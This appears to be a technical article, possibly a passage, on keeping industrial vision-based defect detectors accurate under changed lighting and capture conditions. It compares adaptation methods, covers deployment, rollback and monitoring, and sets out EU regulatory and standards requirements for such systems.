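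RoDA raised the average AUROC on corrupted images from PatchCore's 81.1% to 91.3% on MVTec AD and from 62.3% to 71.0% on Real-IAD. GNL, which used no images from the new conditions, reached 89.6% and 68.4%, respectively.

RoDA adapted on 20% of the images from the changed conditions, about 23 per product on MVTec AD, and tested on the rest. Adapting on all the images, including the test images, gave an upper bound of 92.9%, and adapting on 20% reached more than 98% of that score. The upper bound is still about six points below PatchCore's score on clean images.

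The comparison lists the same clean AUROC, 98.81%, for RoDA and unadapted PatchCore, so RoDA's score appears to be from before adaptation. The adapted detector's performance when the light returns to normal is unknown, so a plant should keep the original version and switch back to it then.

Adaptation can also make detection worse. TTAC, an older method developed for classification, lowered the average AUROC on corrupted MVTec AD images to 63.6%, more than 17 points below PatchCore without adaptation. All these tests used simulated changes, so they are not direct evidence of how adaptation performs with real lamps or cameras.

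### Removing nuisance variation from the features

NFAD and SPARC correct the network's internal features without changing its weights. Suppose two numbers describe how a patch differs from what the detector expects, and dim light affects only the first. A good cap in dim light has the values (5, 1), and a scratched cap in ordinary light has (2, 4). If the score is the length of this vector, the good cap scores 5.1 and the scratched one 4.5. Removing the first number changes the scores to 1 and 4, so the scratched cap correctly scores higher, but this also removes part of the scratch's signal.

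*NFAD* finds such directions without any images from the new conditions. Its detector has a frozen DINOv3 network and a second network that learns to predict DINOv3's features on good parts. The program alters good training images with changes in brightness, contrast, colour and background, and records how the features move. It keeps the 32 main directions of movement, out of 768, as the columns of a matrix $V$. During inspection, it removes them from the difference $r$ between the two networks' features:

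$$r' = r - VV^{\top}r$$

On AeBAD, the set of engine-blade photographs, this raised the average AUROC across the four test sets from 86.7% to 91.0%. The final AUROC was 91.7% under new lighting and 95.6% with a new background, but only 86.0% from a new viewpoint, which the simulated changes don't cover.

Nuisance changes and defects share many of the same directions. On AeBAD, the removed directions accounted for 42% of the squared size of the difference for both defective and normal patches, compared with about 4% expected by chance. The correction still helped because it removed more from normal patches with a new background (52%) or in new light (44%) than from those under the training conditions (40%). Removing 40% under the training conditions also changes scores on ordinary images substantially, so the detector needs a new threshold.

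NFAD is less effective when added to an existing detector. With the best setting for each, it raised the AUROC of RD4AD, ReContrast, PatchCore and GLASS on AeBAD by 1.2 to 1.8 points. It lowered the AUROC of UniAD, a detector trained on many products at once, by up to 4.1 points.

*SPARC* uses up to eight good images from the incoming lot, which inspectors have checked. For each position in the picture, the program averages the features of these images and finds the directions in which they differ from one another. Eight images give at most seven directions. With $\mu$ as the average and $V$ as the directions, it corrects each new feature $f$ as follows:

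$$f' = f - VV^{\top}(f-\mu)$$

For a detector like PatchCore, the program must correct the stored training features in the same way. The parts must also sit in roughly the same place in every image.

Across seven detectors, SPARC raised AUROC by an average of 13.8 points on MVTec AD 2 and AeBAD. However, MVTec AD 2 shows the same physical scenes under several lights, so a scene could appear both in SPARC's eight images and in the test. Removing these shared scenes from the test cut the detectors' average gain on MVTec AD 2 from about 18 points to under 2, and PatchCore's gain from 14.8 points to 0.6. SubspaceAD had the largest remaining gain, at 5.4 points. These smaller gains are the better guide for a production line, which constantly inspects new parts.

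The table gives AUROC before and after each remedy. The rows use different detectors and datasets, so they don't rank the methods.

| Remedy | Ordinary images | Changed images |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation (RD4AD → GNL) | MVTec AD: 98.5 → 98.0 | Corrupted MVTec AD: 79.0 → 89.6 |
| RoDA on PatchCore | MVTec AD: 98.8 → not reported | Corrupted MVTec AD: 81.1 → 91.3 |
| NFAD | MVTec AD: 98.3 → 99.0 | AeBAD: 86.7 → 91.0 |
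| SPARC on PatchCore, shared scenes | VisA: 94.3 → 93.9 | MVTec AD 2: 68.7 → 83.6 |
| SPARC on PatchCore, new scenes | – | MVTec AD 2: 68.3 → 68.9 |

SPARC's loss was small on VisA, a set of 12 products photographed under steady conditions, but it can be larger. When PatchCore used CLIP features, SPARC lowered its AUROC by 6.0 points on VisA and by 16.3 points on RAD, another dataset without deliberate changes.

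The eight images also need careful checking. When one of them showed a defective part, PatchCore's gain on MVTec AD 2 fell from 14.8 to 11.7 points, and when four did, it became a loss of 1.7 points. If 1% of parts are defective, eight unchecked images have about an 8% chance of including at least one defective part.

### What happens to ordinary images

| Remedy | What it needs | What it can repair | Effect on ordinary images |
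|---|---|---|---|
| Better light, housing or mount | Access to the line | The capture changes it prevents, including lost detail | None if it restores the original conditions |
| Separate thresholds | A signal of the condition and about 300 good parts for each | Shifted scores | None while the signal is right |
| Real photographs | Parts photographed under each change | Changes that leave defects visible | Retraining can add errors |
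| Augmentation | A realistic simulation | Changes that leave defects visible | Retraining can add errors |
| RoDA | Unlabelled images from the new conditions | Part of the lost separation | The network changes, with unknown results |
| NFAD | Good training images and simulated changes | Part of the loss, mostly from light and background | The weights stay the same, but scores change |
| SPARC | Up to eight checked images and aligned parts | Little on new scenes for most detectors | The weights stay the same, but scores change |

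A plant can protect accuracy on ordinary images by using any of the software remedies only when a sensor detects the changed condition. For example, if the lamps are dim one day in five, running the augmented model that adds four misses a day all the time saves an average of 124 false rejects a day, counting each miss as 50 false rejects. Using it only on dim days saves 361 and cuts the average number of extra misses from 4 a day to 0.8. Even if the sensor selects the wrong model one day in 20, the saving is still about 331.

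### Choosing a remedy

Augmentation is the better choice when conditions change too quickly or unpredictably for the plant to control or recognise. For example, daylight on a shiny part may change from one photograph to the next, leaving no time to collect images or set a threshold. Even then, the defects must stay visible, the simulation must match real photographs, and the new model must pass its test on ordinary images.

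Augmentation is the worse choice when a simple repair would remove the cause, or when blur or glare has erased the defect. It is unnecessary if a steady change has only shifted the scores, since a second threshold would correct that without retraining. A plant with a few good images from a new condition could try RoDA or SPARC, but it should test them on parts not shown in those images.

Augmentation can also be combined with other remedies. RoDA's average AUROC on corrupted MVTec AD images was 87.5% without the altered copies and 91.3% with them. In a plant, the most useful combination is likely to be better lighting followed by mild augmentation. If new lamps keep the brightness within 10% of its original level, the training images need to vary only that much, which is less likely to hide faint scratches than darkening the images by half.

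The engineers should fix the lamps first, repeat the survey, and then decide how much augmentation the line still needs, because a repair changes the break-even calculation. If new lamps reduce dim days from one in five to one in 50, the model with four extra misses goes from being 124 false rejects a day better than the old model to 254 worse.

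## Putting the model into service and meeting legal and technical standards

A model and the system around it often change between testing and production. Engineers may compress the model to run on a small computer beside the belt, different software may prepare the images, and the production camera may differ from the one used in testing. Each change can undo some of the robustness gained from augmentation, so engineers need to repeat the tests on the complete system.

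### Testing the model as it will run

Quantisation, a common form of compression, stores a network's numbers less precisely. Training often uses 32 bits for each number, while the compressed version may use 8, which allow only 256 different values. For an internal value $z$ that is never negative, the compressed value is:

$$\hat{z}=s\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{\min(z,R)}{s}\right),\qquad s=\frac{R}{255}$$

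The software chooses the maximum $R$ by running sample images through the network. Suppose ordinary photographs produce values up to 6, so $R = 6$ and rounding changes a value by at most 0.012. If glare produces values up to 9, the compressed network reduces every value above 6 to 6. It would behave almost exactly like the original on ordinary images but could lose information under glare. Adding photographs with glare to the sample would raise $R$ to 9 and make the rounding errors 50% larger. The sample should therefore cover the capture changes from the survey, and the engineers should check that the network still detects faint defects with the coarser rounding.

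Equal clean accuracy before and after compression is weak evidence that the model is still robust, since clean accuracy barely predicted robustness even among networks that differed only in their random seed. Suppose that in dim light the original model from the example line rejected 45 of 300 good parts, while the augmented model rejects 11 before compression and 30 after. If both versions of the augmented model reject 3 parts in ordinary light, testing only in that light would not reveal that compression has undone more than half of the improvement.

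Pruning, which sets a network's least important weights to zero, carries a similar risk. Some of those weights may matter only for rare images, so the engineers should count misses for each defect type again. Compressing a detector like PatchCore usually means storing fewer patches. If the threshold stays the same, this can add false rejects but not misses, which is the opposite of the effect of adding altered copies. If compression removes the few patches that came from dim light, the detector will start rejecting good parts in dim light again.

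Image preparation can matter as much as compression. Suppose the software shrinks each photograph to a quarter of its width, and a vertical scratch is 2 pixels wide. Keeping every fourth pixel loses the scratch completely half the time, while averaging blocks of four pixels always keeps a trace of it, at no more than half its original contrast. A model trained on images resized one way may therefore miss scratches in images resized the other way.

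Three runs on the same parts help engineers find why a model's scores differ between development and production. They first score stored photographs with the original model and software, then score the same files on the production computer. Any difference between these two runs comes from model compression or image preparation. Finally, they photograph the parts with the production camera and score those images. They should set the threshold only after this third run, and repeat all three after replacing the camera or updating the software.

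### Running the new model beside the old one

In the next step, often called shadow mode, both models receive every image from the line, but only the old model controls the sorting gate. If the new model is already final, the same run can supply the 16 days of disagreements needed for the non-inferiority test.

It also reveals problems that stored photographs cannot, such as slow responses. If the new model returns its result too late for one part in 10,000, two parts a day will reach the gate without a result. The gate should reject those parts. The new model also needs its own computer, or enough spare capacity, so that it does not slow down the old model.

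Inspectors then examine the parts on which the models disagree. The line already removes parts that the old model rejects, but the plant also has to divert those that only the new model rejects. These would normally continue to the customer, and inspectors would never find the defects that the old model misses.

A run of this length may not include every important condition. If the lamps are dim one day in five, independently from day to day, a 16-day run has about a 97% chance of including dim light. But if someone knocks the camera one day in 200, the run has only about an 8% chance of including that. The engineers can recreate rare conditions during a break in production, with known parts, rather than wait for them.

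### Switching over and going back

A plant with several lines should switch one to the new model first and keep a similar line on the old one, so that engineers can separate the model's effect from other changes. Suppose the share of flagged parts rises from 2.0% to 2.6% on the switched line and from 2.0% to 2.5% on the other. Something that affected both lines, such as a new batch of metal, probably caused most of the increase, and the new model only about 0.1 points.

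The old model should keep running in the background and must be ready to take over with its own threshold, image preparation and camera settings. Mixing the two models' settings can be dangerous, because the new model may miss many more defects with the old model's threshold. The engineers should practise switching back to the old model, and time it, before the new one goes into service. If the plant later changes its lamps or camera, they must also retest the old model, since it may no longer work well enough to be a fallback.

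The plant should decide in advance what will trigger a return to the old model, because people who have spent months on a new one may be slow to give it up. Some alarms need a different response. If the lamps fail, for example, returning to the less robust old model would add false rejects.

| What happens | First response |
|---|---|
| Inspectors confirm more extra misses than the agreed margin allows | Return to the old model |
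| The new model stops answering or answers late | Treat the parts as rejects and return to the old model |
| The model passes a reference part with a dangerous defect | Stop automatic release and recheck parts made since the last good check |
| Both models flag many more parts and the images are darker | Repair the lamps and keep the more robust model |
| Both models flag many more parts and the images look normal | Inspect the parts for a production fault or new material |

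The time between checks determines how many parts a failure puts in doubt. With two shifts a day and one check at the start of each, the example line might have to recheck about 9,800 passed parts.

### Monitoring without true labels

Once the new model is in control, nobody knows the true condition of most parts. The plant can monitor the scores, the number of flagged parts, a set of reference parts, and a sample of passed parts that people inspect by hand. None of these is enough alone. Suppose the model on the example line starts passing all 50 scratched parts a day instead of just one.

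| Signal | What one day would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of all scores | A change of at most 0.25 percentage points | Defective parts are only 1% of production |
| Number of flagged parts | A fall from 394 to 345 | Real defects also vary from day to day |
| 300 random passed parts | A 55% chance of finding at least one missed defect | Small rises in misses take months to detect |
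| Reference parts | A miss at the next check, if the cause affects them too | They never include new kinds of defect |

The first row concerns the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is the largest change in the share of parts that score below any given value. With 20,000 parts on each of two days, the gap would have to reach about 1.4 percentage points to be significant in a standard statistical test, so every scratch could be lost without the test detecting it. The same test would flag a harmless shift in the scores of good parts, so the size of a shift and its distance from the threshold matter more than its statistical significance.

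The number of flagged parts is better monitored weekly than daily. Chance alone gives the daily count a standard deviation of about 20, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would miss a fall of 49. Over five days, the fall would total 245 and the standard deviation would be about 44, so the same rule would catch it. The plant should set the limits from its own records, because the true number of defects also varies.

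Reference parts are most useful for detecting changes in the camera, lamps or software. At each check, staff send the same good and defective parts through the system and compare the scores with those recorded at acceptance. If a scratched cap scored 0.82 then and scores 0.61 now, the model still rejects it at a threshold of 0.48, but the cap has lost more than half of its margin above the threshold. Staff can therefore see the problem before the model misses a defect. Handling can damage or dirty the parts, so the plant should keep a spare set. A small grey card in the corner of the picture can show separately whether the light has changed.

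Manual inspection is the only one of the four that can reveal unfamiliar defects in passed parts, but it is slow when the model works well. If the model misses 4 defective parts a day, inspecting 300 random passed parts a day would find one about every 16 days. Inspectors can find more by concentrating on parts that scored just below the threshold. If half of the misses are among the 196 highest-scoring passed parts, inspecting those would find two a day, compared with one about every 25 days from 196 random parts. The plant still needs a random sample, because a model can give a defective part a very low score.

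### Inspecting parts and protecting people

EU law treats a camera that looks for scratches differently from one that stops a robot when a worker comes too close. The EU's AI Act places its main technical duties on "high-risk" systems, which include certain safety components of regulated products and a separate list of sensitive uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the act with effect from 27 July 2026. Under the amendment, AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that only checks the appearance of caps will therefore normally fall outside the high-risk rules.

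The legal position is less clear for a plant that inspects brake discs, because a missed crack could endanger a driver but the inspection camera is not a component of the car. A plant with such a product should get legal advice rather than rely on the words "quality control" alone.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. A system's instructions must state its accuracy and the metrics used. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself or its surroundings, which suppliers can address with a backup or fail-safe plan. The article does not prescribe augmentation or set a minimum accuracy, so a buyer learns very little about how many defects a model misses from a supplier's claim to "meet Article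 15". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's provisions.

Article 15 does not apply yet, and the amendment postponed it.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the older Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for the sensitive uses listed in its Annex III |
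| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products listed in its Annex I |
| By 2 August 2028 | Matching AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

Except for some used by public authorities, high-risk systems in service before the relevant date come under the act only if their design later changes significantly. Whether retraining with augmentation counts as a significant change may depend on how much it alters the system.

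Since the amendment, Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery, and the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, gives a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety.

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in its consolidated version on EUR-Lex, defines a safety function as one that protects against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A conveyor with an automatic gate is machinery, so its moving parts must be safe even if the model only looks for scratches. But the regulation does not limit how many scratches the model may miss. A model that stops a robot to protect people has a safety function, and the error rates acceptable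 for caps would be unacceptable there, since a 2% miss rate would mean the robot fails to stop for one person in 50.

The required assessment depends on the kind of device. Devices that detect people are on a list of products that manufacturers can assess themselves if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards, which are technical standards officially recognised in EU law. According to a European Parliament summary, an independent body must assess products on a stricter list, which includes safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

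It is unclear whether a model that stops learning before it is installed is "self-evolving". The certification company Intertek argues in *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* that even a model with fixed parameters may qualify if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs, but this is one company's reading. According to IBF Solutions, the Commission's guide to the regulation is due in the fourth quarter of 2026, and draft chapters dated 18 October are available. Until the classification is clearer, a manufacturer of a learned person detector should discuss it with an assessment body early, because an independent assessment could delay the release.

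The regulation also affects updates. Machines must be able to identify the software they need to operate safely, and the log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. For self-evolving systems, records of safety-related decisions must be available for one year. A factory that builds such a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer, so it cannot leave these duties to a supplier. Ordinary inspection systems do not need these safety records, but a similar log of models and thresholds would make the cause of a rise in misses much easier to find.

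Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion article, criticises the amendment for leaving machinery without equivalent AI-specific duties until as late as August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply in the meantime. Manufacturers may also rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one as published, on quality management. That standard does not replace testing whether a person detector works in dim light.

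### Acceptance tests and technical standards

For ordinary inspection, the contract between buyer and supplier will usually matter more than these laws. The German guideline series VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 helps them write it. Metrology News' *Image Processing VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 Part 2 Standard Clarified and Expanded* describes a revised draft of Part 2, published in May 2024, which covers the requirements for a vision system, with particular emphasis on influencing factors and their effects. The results of a site survey therefore belong in the written requirements.

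Part 3 of VDI's *Machine vision/industrial image processing* (2017) covers acceptance tests for systems that sort parts into classes. It notes that such tests were already standard for systems that measure parts, where engineers can calculate the measurement uncertainty. According to *Tipps für die Bewertung von Bildverarbeitungssystemen* (2017), a press release from VDI, the German engineers' association, acceptance depends on whether the system reaches the agreed performance and assigns parts to defect types with the agreed certainty. The release adds that one procedure can hardly suit every task. Part 3.1 of the series, *Machine vision/industrial image processing* (2020), focuses on testing classification performance. A buyer can use these guidelines to structure the test, but the contract still has to set the margins for misses and false rejects.

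Two international documents have narrower uses. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural network robustness covers formal methods, which can prove that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a defined range. Such a proof might cover every uniform brightness change of up to 10%, but it could not show that the plant's lamps will stay within that range. ISO/PAS 8800 concerns the safety of AI in road vehicles, so it is relevant to a car's pedestrian-detection camera but not to a factory camera that inspects the car's paint.

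### What to ask a supplier

A buyer should ask for evidence about the exact system on offer, rather than about augmentation in general:

- **The system tested:** the model version, compression, image size, camera, image preparation and threshold.
- **Ordinary images:** misses and false rejects for the old and new systems on the same parts, with confidence intervals and the margins set before the test.
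- **Changed images:** the same counts for each real capture change, not just an average or a score on simulated corruptions.
- **Defect types:** the number of different parts and separate causes behind each result, and the misses for each type.
- **Training:** every alteration and its range, with examples showing that the mildest defects remain visible.
- **Comparison model:** results for a model retrained in the same way without the added augmentation.
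- **Selection:** how many models the supplier trained, how it chose this one, and whether the final test images played any part in the choice.
- **Service:** the parallel-running records, the monitoring plan, the triggers for a return, and the measured time it takes.
- **Protection of people:** the risk assessment, the declaration of conformity and, where the law requires one, the independent body's certificate.

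A supplier can't produce all of this before it has access to the buyer's parts. A sensible compromise is a joint acceptance test in which the buyer provides new photographs but withholds the labels until the supplier has handed over the model's decisions. This prevents the supplier from tuning the model on the labels.

Figures from another customer's running line would also be useful if they separate the model's effect from that of other changes. A fall from 198 to 120 false rejects a day is weak evidence for augmentation if the customer installed new lamps in the same month. The studies of Procter & Gamble's printed codes and the Swedish plant's glue lines compared models on collected photographs, so they do not provide this before-and-after evidence. The buyer should ask a reference customer for the misses as well as the false rejects, how inspectors found the misses, and whether the old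 model ran on the same parts during the comparison.
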